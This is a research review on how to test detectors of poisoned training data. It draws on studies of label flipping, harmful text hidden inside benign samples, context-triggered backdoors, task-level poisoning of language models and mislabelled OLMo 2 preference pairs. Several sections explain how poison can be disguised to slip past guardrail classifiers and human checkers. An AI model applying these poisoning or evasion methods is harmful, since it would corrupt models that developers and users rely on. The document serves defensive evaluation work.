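The comparisons between random and targeted label flips are uneven. On CIFAR-10, the random flips corrupted 10,000 labels across all ten classes, while the targeted ones corrupted 1,000 in a single class. A fairer test would put 1,000 mislabelled images into the dog class in both cases, drawing them from all the other classes in one and only from the cats in the other.

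Their results show that targeted flips are easier to overlook. Random flips lowered the model's accuracy from 95.3% to 71.8%, which a developer would notice. With targeted flips, accuracy was still 91.8%, even though the attack caused the intended mistake 27.6% of the time.

### What human checkers catch

Zeng and colleagues also recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies to look for poison by eye. They made sixteen sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, used a different attack to poison 100 images in each set, and gave each set to three people. These people saw each image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

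The checkers caught 91.7% of the images with flipped labels and 89.2% of those with changes to both label and input, but less than 14% of those with changes only to the input. They also wrongly flagged 9.1% of the clean images, so they were hardly more likely to flag an input-only poisoned image than a clean one. At these rates, a checker looking at one of the input-only sets would flag about 96 images, about one in seven of which would be poisoned.

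If we give the three types equal weight, the checkers caught about 65% of the poison, but this average describes none of the types well. A tester who used only flipped labels would have concluded that human inspection is a good safeguard. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and people might notice more changes in sharper photographs.

### Comparing the data with a clean set

Many defences need a small set of clean examples, and a few bad examples in that set can do more damage than many in the training data. One detector that Zeng and colleagues tested found 99.95% of the poisoned images when it had 100 clean images for comparison, but only 3.1% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

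The damage again depends on the type of corruption. A training method that protects against wrong labels reached 91.2% accuracy with 100 correctly labelled images and 81.8% when 20 of them were mislabelled. Ordinary training reached 70.0%.

Kessler, Le and Nguyen (2024), in *SAVA*, also start from a clean set. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one collection into another by matching their examples. The cost of matching a training example with input $x$ and label $y$ to a clean example with input $x'$ and label $y'$ is

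$$C = d(x,x') + c\,W(y,y')$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the inputs, $c$ is a constant, and $W$ measures how different the training inputs labelled $y$ are from the clean inputs labelled $y'$. SAVA scores each training example by how much the total cost would rise if that example had more weight. It works on small batches because the full table of costs would take too much memory, 74 GB for 100,000 training examples and as many clean ones.

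Kessler and colleagues tested SAVA on four types of corruption. The formula suggests which types should be hard to detect. If a dog photograph is labelled "fish", matching it with clean dog photographs makes the label term large, and matching it with clean fish photographs makes the input term large, so it should get a high score either way. A small change to the input with a correct label adds almost nothing to either term, so it should be harder to detect.

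Targeted flips should fall in between, for the same reason that the mislabelled bank emails didn't stand out. If many cats are labelled "dog", the training images labelled "dog" become more like clean images of cats, and $W$ between the two sets gets smaller.

### When the detector learns from the contaminated data

Outlier methods have a further weakness if they learn what is normal from the same data they are supposed to check. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, using readings from a small water-treatment plant built for research. They contaminated readings that were supposed to be normal, trained eleven detectors on them, and measured how well the detectors recognised attacks on the plant in new data. The experiment therefore tests how contamination affects a detector, not whether the detector can find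 the contamination.

There were three kinds of contamination:

- **Random injection** adds randomly chosen readings from attacks and treats them as normal.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- **Feature noise** slightly changes some of the normal readings and adds none.

Ozbek and colleagues applied each kind at 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set. These rates don't match exactly across kinds, because adding one attack reading for every ten normal ones gives an injection rate of 9.1%, while changing one in ten gives 10%.

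Adding attack readings did the most damage, especially to detectors based on distances or local density. Four detectors stayed fairly stable, including the simple statistical method PCA, and the neural networks fell in between. The detectors that did best with clean training data weren't necessarily the most stable.

Distance-based detectors probably suffered most because they compare each new reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, so one injected attack reading can make similar attacks look normal. The test may exaggerate this effect because Ozbek and colleagues divided the readings at random for most of the detectors. Moments from the same attack could therefore end up in both the training and test sets, and an injected reading might be almost identical to the one the detector had to recognise.

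Noise had little effect, but the amount added was very small. The typical change was 15% of a sensor's normal variation, so even changing a tenth of the readings would raise the variance of the training data by only about 0.2%. Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that the result applies only to the noise they tested.

The similarity-targeted version also shows how hard it is to define similarity to benign data. If a valve is fully open half the time and fully closed the other half, its average position is half open. An attack that leaves the valve half open matches that average but resembles none of the normal readings, so a detector that compares neighbours would easily spot it.

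### One behaviour, seven ways to train it

The experiments above change the corruption but don't check that each version affects the model equally. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They studied model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a behaviour so they can test methods for finding it. These methods inspect the trained model rather than its training examples, so the results don't directly measure how well any detector of unsafe data works.

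They planted three harmless behaviours in small language models with about a billion parameters: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each behaviour, producing 61 models in all. In one method, they added the relevant examples to the original preference data of the open model OLMo 2 and repeated that stage of its training. In the others, they trained a finished model further on preference pairs, sample answers or documents that conveyed the behaviour, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data.

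For each behaviour, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that all the models showed it about equally often, but they didn't match these rates across behaviours. The OLMo models mentioned submarines in about 75% to 80% of answers to military questions, but favoured Italian food in only about 9% to 15% of answers about food.

One inspection method, the logit lens, translates a model's internal activations into words. Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the difference between the trained model and the original, and measured how much of the probability fell on words related to the planted behaviour. These are the results for submarines at the last layer of OLMo:

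| Training method | Answers that mention submarines | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs in the original training data | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs afterwards, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs afterwards, alone | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Sample answers afterwards, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Sample answers afterwards, alone | 75.2% | 68.7% |

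The first model showed the behaviour slightly more often than the last, but the behaviour was about 20 times as visible in the last model. The original OLMo mentioned submarines in 20.7% of answers.

Models with the examples in their original training data were often the hardest to inspect, but few other patterns held for every behaviour and method. With one inspection method, adding unrelated data made the behaviour harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. The submarine behaviour was less visible when a language model generated the examples entirely than when the researchers adapted them from existing conversations.

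Szablewski and colleagues then trained 96 more models on answers written by models with the planted behaviours. An activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, helped identify the right behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models but only 16.3% on these copies. They suggest this is because direct training uses stylistically unnatural text that leaves traces in the model, while a copy learns from another model's ordinary answers.

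Chance in training doesn't seem to explain the differences. Retraining the cake-baking models with the data in other orders hardly changed the results. But the cake-baking behaviour was generally hard to find in any model, so its scores had little room to vary.

Nobody has shown that training-data detectors vary as much. But gradient and representation methods depend on the trained model, so it seems plausible that their scores also change with the training method.

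### Two problems with flipping preference labels

Szablewski and colleagues considered making some of their training data by label flipping, but dropped the idea for two reasons. Flipping works only if the data already contain enough pairs in which only the rejected response shows the target behaviour, such as favouring Italian food. It also interferes with the original purpose of the data. A labeller may have rejected a response because it was unhelpful or unsafe, and the flipped pair would then teach that fault along with the planted behaviour.

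The second problem also affects tests of detectors. If a detector flags the flipped pair, we don't know whether it detected the preference for Italian food or just an unhelpful answer marked as better. A detector could therefore score well even if it can't find the planted behaviour.

They rewrote the preferred response or generated a new pair instead. In the cake-baking data, the two responses in a pair differ in only one fact, such as whether to bake at 350°F or 450°F. This removes differences in helpfulness, length and tone within a pair, but a language model wrote both responses, so it doesn't make the pair look like the rest of the data.

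### Matched controls

A matched control is a benign example made in the same way as an injected harmful one. It shows whether a detector reacts to the harm or to traces of the injection. For example, the test of CLASP, a detector of harmful strings in the text that a language model reads, includes benign strings inserted at the same positions as the harmful ones, so a detector can't succeed just by detecting an insertion. CLASP's test covers model inputs, but testers could use the same kind of control for training data.

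The right control depends on how the tester makes the unsafe examples. If a language model rewrites some responses to make them harmful, it should also rewrite others without changing their meaning. If the unsafe conversations come from another collection, such as ToxicChat, harmless messages from that collection can serve as controls. The refusals in *DATE-LM* control for the topic of a request but not for traces left by rewriting or by the source collection.

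Suppose a tester adds 100 unsafe examples and 100 matched controls, which are harmless examples made in the same way, to 10,000 ordinary conversations. The detector flags 90 of the unsafe examples, 80 of the controls and 100 of the ordinary conversations. Its false positive rate is only 1.8% on all benign examples but 80% on the controls, so only the ten-point gap between 90% and 80% can come from recognising harm. The tester should therefore report the rate for the controls separately.

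As a related check, Szablewski and colleagues ran the judge for each behaviour on models trained to show a different one, to measure how often it gave false positives. With activation oracles, the submarine judge's estimated false-positive rate on the Italian-food models was at most 6.4% at one layer. Nearly all of these false positives came from a single prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines.

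### A test with several kinds of poison

The heterogeneous test that Pan and colleagues called for could vary five things:

| What varies | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Source | two public collections and one written for the test |
| Type of corruption | flipped preferences, rewritten responses, added conversations |
| Intended effect | help with crimes, gender bias, bad medical advice |
| Injection rate | 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% |
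| Resemblance to benign data | openly harmful, or disguised as ordinary examples |

If all the medical advice comes from one collection and all the gender bias from another, a difference in detector scores could reflect either the source of the examples or their effect. The tester should vary source and effect separately where possible.

Testers also have to decide whether to keep the injection rate or the effect on the model constant, because the same number of examples can change a model a little or a lot, depending on their type. To make OLMo favour Italian food about equally often, Szablewski and colleagues used 224 documents, 1,632 sample answers or 2,560 preference pairs when they added no unrelated data. They also changed the size of the training steps, so these counts don't measure the strength of the examples exactly, but they show that a tester usually can't match both the rate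 and the effect. A test at equal rates shows how well the detector performs on a given amount of poison, while a test at equal effect shows how well it finds whatever amount of poison causes a given amount of harm.

The tester can then set one score threshold, such as the one at which the detector flags 1% of benign examples, and report recall for each type of poison. Precision is harder to report by type because a false alarm doesn't belong to any one type. To compute AUPRC for one type, the tester should rank its examples together with the benign ones and leave out the other injected examples. Otherwise, correctly ranking another type of poison near the top would count as a mistake.

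Testers should also hold out one type of corruption when they tune the detector, and then test on that type, because a method that does best on one type can fail on another. On CIFAR-10, spectral filtering had the best score of the five older methods on random flips, at 20, but it scored 104 on targeted flips, slightly worse than chance. The best of the five on targeted flips was the method that compares images with a reconstructed class centre. It scored 1,000 on one of the input-only attacks, meaning every image it picked from the attacked class was poisoned.

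Recall needs to be reported separately for each type of corruption because average recall depends on the mix of types. Suppose a detector finds 95% of type A, 90% of type B and 10% of type C, which is close to what the human checkers achieved on flipped labels, combined changes and input-only changes, respectively. If $w_t$ is the share of type $t$ in the poison and $r_t$ is the recall for that type, total recall is $\sum_t w_t r_t$.

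| | Recall | Share in the test | Share in the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 95% | one third | 10% |
| Type B | 90% | one third | 10% |
| Type C | 10% | one third | 80% |
| Total recall | | 65% | 26.5% |

The same detector has less than half the recall it had in the test. With an injection rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 1%, its precision would also fall, from about 40% to 21%.

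Two detectors can also rank differently in the test and on real data. A detector that finds 60% of every type would score below this one's 65% in the test, but would find more than twice as much poison in the real data. A poisoner who knows which detector a developer uses may choose type C on purpose, so the lowest recall on any type is more informative than the average.

### Objections to this design

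Such a test takes a lot of compute. Covering every combination of the settings above requires 162 data sets, and training on each one three times takes 486 runs, even before any retraining on filtered data. Compute already limits much smaller studies. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only a billion parameters but could repeat the training in other data orders for just one behaviour. Zeng and colleagues dropped self-influence from their ImageNet tests because it took too long. On CIFAR-10, self-influence needed about five and a half hours after training, while Meta-Sift needed about eight minutes in total.

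Putting several types of poison into one training set takes less compute than testing each type separately, but the types may affect one another. If one type weakens the model's refusals in general, the model may give harmful answers that another type was meant to teach, and an attribution method could attribute those answers to the wrong examples. Training on a few of the types separately would show whether this happens.

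Dividing the poison into types also makes each group small. If 97 unsafe examples were split evenly into ten types, each type would have about ten. A recall of nine out of ten has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98%, compared with about 83% to 94% for 90 out of 100. But 100 examples of each type would mean 1,000 in total, which would require a million training examples at an injection rate of 0.1%. A smaller test with a higher injection rate can be used to calculate the precision at 0.1%, but only if the detector's scores don't depend on the injection rate.

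Any mixture of corruption types is arbitrary because nobody knows how common each type is in real poisoned data. Reporting results separately for each type avoids guessing the proportions, but someone still has to choose which types to include. Splitting one type into three similar ones would triple its weight in a simple average, and a developer could use this to make a detector look better.

If every research group chooses its own list, their results will also be hard to compare. A simple injection from one public collection is less realistic, but different groups can repeat it exactly, so it is worth keeping as a shared part of more varied tests.

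Holding out a type of corruption shows how well a detector works on examples its developer didn't tune it on. This only partly solves the problem of unknown poison, because the tester had to know about the type to include it. The held-out type may also share a source or writing style with the others, in which case the detector has effectively been tuned on part of it.

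## Tests with harmful examples that look ordinary

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, human checkers caught most wrong labels but missed most images that had been altered but kept their original labels. A poisoner who wants to escape notice will prefer changes that people miss, so a detector also needs testing on harmful examples that look ordinary.

Disguising a harmful example can remove the cue that a detector relies on. A content classifier has little to detect if the harm is a small part of a useful example, or if each example is harmless by itself. Some attribution methods assume that poisoned examples have an unusually strong influence on the model, which may not be true. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed in 2018 that outlier filters can fail against poison chosen to evade them. Three papers from 2026 test newer defences against less obvious poison.

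### Harmful text inside useful examples

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, hid harmful material inside otherwise useful training examples. They then tested two guardrail models, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, content classifiers that developers use to screen data and conversations. Both models blocked far fewer of the disguised examples than of the openly harmful ones, with both collections of harmful material they tried. An and colleagues call this a stress test and don't claim that the disguise would fool every detector.

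A guardrail classifies each example as a whole, so it may miss a short harmful passage surrounded by harmless text. A developer could split each example into passages and run the guardrail on each one, but this would cause more false alarms. If the guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, each example has ten passages, and the errors are independent, it will flag $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%, of the harmless examples.

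An and colleagues change the training instead. Their method, DR-SFT, reduces how much the model learns from individual words that seem to belong to a harmful answer. It uses two reference models: the original safety-trained model, and a copy that the researchers made unsafe by training it on 2,500 harmful answers. Let $p_s$ be the probability that the safe model gives to the next word in a training example, and $p_u$ the probability that the unsafe copy gives to it. With the settings in the paper, DR-SFT multiplies the ordinary gradient for that word by approximately

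$$w = \min\left(1,\; \frac{2p_s}{p_s+p_u}\right)$$

If both models give a word a probability of 30%, $w$ is 1 and the model learns from the word as usual. If the safe model gives it 1% and the unsafe copy 40%, $w$ is about 0.05, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

DR-SFT doesn't produce a list of bad examples, so its recall can't be compared with a detector's. An and colleagues measured the attack success rate after training. In each cell of this table, the first figure is for ordinary fine-tuning and the second is for DR-SFT. All three columns use the same collection of harmful material.

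| Model | Openly harmful examples | Hidden in maths problems | Hidden in dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87.8% → 2.1% | 42.2% → 1.3% | 77.2% → 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% → 1.8% | 81.2% → 33.3% | 83.3% → 40.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91.5% → 3.9% | 91.5% → 42.0% | 90.0% → 75.4% |

DR-SFT kept the attack success rate below 4% when the harmful examples were open, but the rate ranged from 1.3% to 75.4% when they were hidden. Testing only with openly harmful examples would have missed the higher rates. DR-SFT still did better than ordinary training and two other defences in every case. The disguise may not explain the whole gap between the two results, because the openly harmful training sets were much smaller and contained no useful examples. Fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries without any hidden material also gave rates of 20% to 25%.

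Every example in these disguised training sets contained harmful material, which is unrealistic. An and colleagues therefore repeated the maths test with Qwen, using sets in which fewer examples contained hidden harmful material. When 5% of the examples contained it, DR-SFT reduced the attack success rate from 51.5% to 29.6%. When 1% did, DR-SFT reduced the attack success rate from 31.8% to 16.3%.

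They also trained models to misbehave only in certain contexts. After ordinary fine-tuning, these models gave harmful answers to at most 1.8% of requests outside those contexts and 71–91% of requests inside them. A tester who checked only requests outside those contexts would have wrongly concluded that the injected examples had no effect. DR-SFT lowered the rate inside those contexts to 20–49%.

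The unsafe copy has a similar role to a reference set. An and colleagues trained it on a different collection from the ones they injected, but the collections cover many of the same kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violations. They warn that DR-SFT may fail on harm that the unsafe copy hasn't learned.

### Do poisoned examples have unusually high influence?

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) look for poisoned examples in the training data of models that summarise documents. Each one pairs a real document with a bad summary that reverses the document's sentiment, contains toxic language, changes a fact or describes a demographic group in a biased way.

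Their detector estimates how strongly each training example influences the model's loss on 1,000 clean documents and keeps the most influential 20%. It then runs an automatic check for each of the four faults and flags any example that fails at least one. The 20% cut-off relies on the assumption that poison must have a disproportionate influence to change the model.

Their measurements seem to support this. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, the top 20% of the ranking contained 71% to 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the type of fault. A random ranking would put about 20% there.

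This is good evidence only if the researchers chose which examples to poison without considering influence. Their earlier paper, *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2024), used influence to make that choice. The 2026 paper builds on this work but doesn't explain how they selected examples for the standard test. It describes a harder test that spreads the poison across influence levels instead of concentrating it among high-influence examples, which suggests that the standard test did concentrate it there. If so, the standard test partly built in the assumption that poisoned examples have high influence, and finding them near the top of the ranking is much less surprising.

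In the harder test, a third of the poisoned examples had high influence, a third medium and a third low. Recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, and precision from 89.2% to 84.6%. The assumption therefore affects the detector's results, but it's hard to tell how much.

If the three levels are equal parts of the final ranking, at most a third of the poison could be in the top 20%, so a recall of 73.8% would be impossible. One explanation is that the levels describe the examples before the researchers altered them, and that a bad summary raised the influence of many. This would support the assumption. Another is that recall counts only the poison that reached the top 20%.

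The standard results suggest that the second explanation is right. For one model, the top 20% contained 86% of the examples with reversed sentiment, but the reported recall is 93%. The later checks can only remove examples, so recall over all the poison can't exceed 86%. If 93% is the share of the poison in the top 20% that the checks caught, total recall is $0.86 \times 0.93$, or about 80%. The same calculation gives total recall between 60% and 80% across all the models and faults.

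Thota and Nilizadeh report no results for a data set in which all the poison has low influence, which would be the most direct challenge to their assumption.

There is also a gap in the reasoning behind the assumption. An attack needs a large combined effect on the model, but each example doesn't need a large effect of its own. If $m$ poisoned examples have an average influence of $\bar{I}$ on the behaviour, their combined influence is roughly

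$$I_{\text{total}} \approx m\bar{I}$$

A thousand examples could have the same combined influence as a hundred that are each ten times as influential. Thota and Nilizadeh poison up to half of the training data in some tests, so each poisoned example could have quite little influence.

Averaging over many documents can also hide a narrow effect. Suppose seven of the 1,000 clean documents are about one company, and a poisoned example changes the loss by 1 on each of those seven and by 0 on the rest. Its average influence is 0.007. A harmless example that changes the loss by 0.01 on every document has an average influence of 0.01, so it ranks higher, even though the poisoned example affects summaries about the company a hundred times as much.

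A better test would choose training examples at random and measure their influence before and after replacing their summaries with bad ones. As a control, the researchers could reword other summaries without changing their meaning. If influence rises much more for the bad summaries than for the reworded ones, the assumption holds for that type of poison.

The automatic checks have a similar problem, because they look for the same four faults that the researchers injected. The influence ranking could pick up another kind of poison, but the detector would flag it only if it also failed one of the four checks. Thota and Nilizadeh acknowledge that new attacks may require new checks.

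### Poison that affects one task

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poison that affects a model only on one particular task, such as writing a short verse. On that task, the model inserts content chosen by the attacker, without needing a special trigger. The content can be as ordinary as the name of a country. A single poem that mentions Guatemala contains nothing for a content classifier to flag, so the problem becomes visible only when many poems mention it.

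Their method inspects the trained model and doesn't need the training data. It compares the fine-tuned model with the base model from which it was made, in two stages:

1. Give both models prompts from 141 candidate tasks, and measure how much their probabilities for the next word differ. Keep the three tasks with the largest average difference.
2. Collect up to 90 answers from each model on each of these tasks. Look for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. Report poisoning if one of them appears in at least 60% of the answers.

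If $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities for the next word $v$, the difference in the first stage is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$D(p,q)=\frac12\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}+\frac12\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{m(v)},\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the first stage only narrows the search.

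Sun and colleagues trained 108 poisoned models from each of two base models, adding 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 benign ones.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned task among the three kept | 73 of 108 | 81 of 108 |
| Poison detected when given the right task | 64 of 108 | 68 of 108 |
| Poison detected and right task reported | 56 of 108 | 61 of 108 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

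The method found the right task in only about half of the Llama models, but many of the attacks were weak. Sun and colleagues call an attack successful if the chosen content appears in at least 60% of the model's answers on the poisoned task. The method found the right task for 45 of the 53 successful attacks on Llama.

Part of this agreement follows from the definitions. The detection threshold is also 60%, and Sun and colleagues measure attack success on the same answers that the second stage searches. They point out that any successful attack must reach the threshold when the content has fixed wording and includes a word that is new to the task. An attack that affects half of the answers counts as unsuccessful, although a developer would want to know about it. The method reported the right task for only 11 of the 55 attacks below 60%.

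The method also depends on the poisoned task being in its list of candidates. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean and reported a wrong task for the other eight. Skipping the first stage and running the second on every candidate task works poorly. In a separate run on all 141 tasks, the second stage flagged 21 of 30 clean models and led to the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones.

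The method also did worse when the benign data was more varied. With 20 benign tasks in the training data, it reported the right task for 8 of 12 poisoned models. With 40 or 100, it was right for at most two, because harmless changes on other tasks pushed the poisoned task out of the top three. Keeping ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight, but the second stage then took over three times as much compute.

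Sun and colleagues also tested 12 attacks designed to avoid repeated phrases. All were weaker than the originals, and the method caught the two that still succeeded. But an earlier attack of this kind had escaped the second stage while remaining above 60%.

An existing method that reconstructs hidden triggers did much worse. It detected two of four models with triggers and none of 18 models with task-level poison, whose scores were no higher than those of clean models. A test using only models with triggers would not have shown that the method misses task-level poison.

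### Are easy tests a useful minimum standard?

One defence of easy injection tests is that many real attackers are probably unskilled. Someone who adds openly harmful conversations to a public data set may not know about influence functions or guardrail models. A detector that can't find such examples would miss the simplest attacks, so it seems reasonable to require every detector to pass an easy test first.

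This is a good reason to run easy tests, but it doesn't show that passing them is enough. We can't judge attackers' skill from known cases alone, because careless attackers are more likely to be caught. Unskilled attackers can also copy published methods. An and colleagues warn that their method of hiding harmful material could be misused.

Even if skilled attackers are rare, they may cause much of the harm that a detector fails to prevent. Suppose 95% of attacks are openly harmful and 5% are disguised, and a detector stops 95% of the open attacks but only 10% of the disguised ones. It stops about 91% of all attacks, but disguised attacks make up 49% of those it misses. If each disguised attack does ten times as much damage as an open one, disguised attacks cause about 90% of the remaining damage.

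If a detector fails on openly harmful examples of the kind it was built to find, developers shouldn't rely on it to find disguised versions. But an attribution method could be correct to give harmful examples low scores. If the model already gives many unsafe answers without any injected examples, as Gemma-2-9B did in Pan and colleagues' experiments, adding harmful examples may teach it very little. A content classifier could still find them, so the two methods may work better together than either does alone.

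Passing an easy test shows that a detector can find harmful examples when the cue it relies on is present. That may justify using it to screen out careless attacks, but the test doesn't measure its recall on disguised ones. To measure that, testers would need to inject the same harmful material in open and disguised forms at the same rate. Much lower recall on the disguised examples would mean that the detector depends on a cue an attacker can remove.

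## Harmful training data found without any injection

Researchers have found that training on some widely used data sets can make a model less safe, even though nobody corrupted the data deliberately. In one case, the cause was mislabelled examples much like those that testers add on purpose. In other cases, nothing in the text looks dangerous, and the harm appears only in the trained model.

### Wrong labels in OLMo 2's preference data

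OLMo 2 is a family of open language models from AllenAI, a research institute that also publishes the training data. After training the model on sample answers, its developers trained it further on 378,341 preference pairs. To make the pairs, they collected answers to each request from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded answer became the preferred response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response.

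Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, who corrected real preference labels at Goodfire, found harmful requests in these data for which the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. In one pair, a user asks for a medieval British insult aimed at someone called Tobi, and the preferred response provides it. GPT-4o probably graded such responses highly because they did what the user asked.

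After preference training, OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests 7.63% of the time when they included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Before preference training, it almost never did. Both versions usually refused when the formatting instruction was absent. OLMo 2 32B complied 25% of the time when the instruction was present.

Some of this harm is mild. One published test prompt asks for something nasty to say when you want to be paid for driving, and the final model wrote a short rant about freeloading. A developer could reasonably think that refusing to write a joke insult is the worse answer, so some of these labels are disputable rather than plainly wrong.

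### How clustering revealed the behaviour

Xiao and Aranguri didn't need to know about this behaviour to find it. For each request $p$, they took the answer $r_0$ from the model before preference training and the answer $r_1$ from the model afterwards. They fed both answers to the earlier model and averaged its internal activations over each one, which we can write as $\bar a(p,r)$. They did the same for the preferred response $r_d^+$ and the rejected response $r_d^-$ in each training pair $d$:

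$$v_p = \bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0) \qquad v_d = \bar a(p_d,r_d^+)-\bar a(p_d,r_d^-)$$

The vector $v_p$ describes how the model's answer changed, and $v_d$ describes the change that the pair teaches. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

If the model used to refuse a request and now complies, a pair in which the compliant response is preferred should get a positive score, and one in which the refusal is preferred should get a negative score.

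Xiao and Aranguri calculated these scores for random samples of real user requests and training pairs, arranged the scores in a table, and used a clustering algorithm to put similar rows and similar columns next to each other. Then they read the examples in each cluster. One cluster showed the model learning to use bold type, and another showed it learning to give longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which only the final model obeyed, together with training pairs in which the preferred response complied.

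The researchers checked the two harmless clusters separately. The final model used about 6.1 bold markers per answer, up from 1.1, and its replies to greetings grew from about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to 34. The same clusters appeared when they drew new random samples.

Unlike most detectors that use gradients or hidden states, this search needs no reference set of known unsafe examples, but someone has to recognise which clusters are dangerous. Once Xiao and Aranguri knew what they were looking for, they built a probe to rank all 378,341 pairs. They generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept 150 for which only the final model misbehaved, and only when the prompt included a formatting instruction. They then averaged the 150 vectors $v_p$ to get the probe.

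Adding the probe to the earlier model's activations raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% for requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed it for requests without one. The probe therefore captures this behaviour and not just harmfulness in general.

### Testing the ranking by retraining

Xiao and Aranguri then removed the highest-ranked pairs, or switched their labels, and repeated the preference training. They compared the probe with a gradient-similarity method called LESS, a language-model judge that rated how toxic each response was, and random selection. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on 120 test prompts, with 100 answers to each. Training on the unchanged data gave 7.63%.

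| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

The reductions of 63% and 78% come from using the probe to remove or switch 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data. When only 3,000 pairs were removed, the judge and gradient similarity worked better than the probe. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become noisy further down the ranking, which could explain why removing 30,000 pairs by gradient similarity worked worse than removing 12,000.

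The probe accounts for only part of the 78% reduction, because switching 30,000 random pairs also cut harmful answers by 35%. Random switching reverses many correct labels, so it probably weakens everything the model learned from preference training, including the harmful behaviour. Scores on a set of school maths problems fit this explanation, falling from 72.5% to 68.5% with random switching and to 68.2% when the probe chose the pairs. Removing the pairs chosen by the probe left the maths score at 72.9%, so a developer might prefer removal even though switching reduced the harmful behaviour more.

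The published margins of error, about half a point or less, account for the choice of test prompts but not for chance differences between training runs. Removing random pairs gave results between 6.67% and 8.18%, with no steady trend as more pairs were removed. This suggests retraining alone can move the result by a point or more, though the variation may be smaller when harmful answers are rarer. All three methods clearly beat random removal in most comparisons, but the probe's 0.75-point lead over the judge with 30,000 pairs removed is less certain.

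Xiao and Aranguri also counted which of the 20 language models had written the preferred responses in the top 3,000 pairs. They removed every pair with a response from the four most over-represented models and retrained. With one variant of the probe, 1.17% of the retrained model's answers were harmful, a reduction of 85%. But the four models had written the preferred response in about a quarter of all pairs, and Xiao and Aranguri did not compare this result with removing the pairs from four randomly chosen models.

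### The cost of each method

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradient similarity and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. For each of the 8,000 candidate prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 100 answers with a formatting instruction and 100 without it from each version of the model, 3.2 million in total, and used a language model to rate them. If rating one of these answers cost as much as rating one response in the $500 ranking, the total would be around $2,100. Their gradient method used the same 150 prompts as the probe, but the judge didn't need them. A smaller search might have been enough, but building the probe from scratch and running it would probably still cost more than $30.

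Fast activation-based scores can also fail where gradient-based methods still work. In *Concept Influence*, the simplest such score was about 20 times faster than influence functions. But it sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples when the training data contained mistakes in school mathematics and the researchers were looking for what made the model "evil". It did well when the training examples resembled the behaviour being tested, as they do in the OLMo 2 case, where both involve complying with harmful requests.

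*Concept Influence* also includes a test on data that nobody had corrupted. The data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When trained on only the 5% that the simple activation score ranked safest, the model scored 0.8 and followed instructions as well as it did after training on the full data. Some of this improvement may come from using less data, since the model became less safe as the researchers added more.

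### A flipped label with an unexpected effect

The OLMo 2 case supports using flipped labels in tests. A tester could take a pair that correctly prefers a refusal, swap the two responses, and get almost the same kind of example as those in the real data. The wrong labels are also visible in the text, which is probably why a judge that read only the responses worked well. A detector that can't find flipped refusals in a test would probably have missed the real pairs too.

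The effect on the model was much harder to anticipate. A tester who flipped some refusals and retrained the model would normally check whether it complies with ordinary harmful requests. OLMo 2 mostly refused those, so the tester might have concluded that the flipped labels had no effect. An and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models that misbehaved only in certain contexts, but they had chosen those contexts themselves. The trigger in OLMo 2 was formatting instructions, which nobody had chosen and a tester would have had no obvious reason to try.

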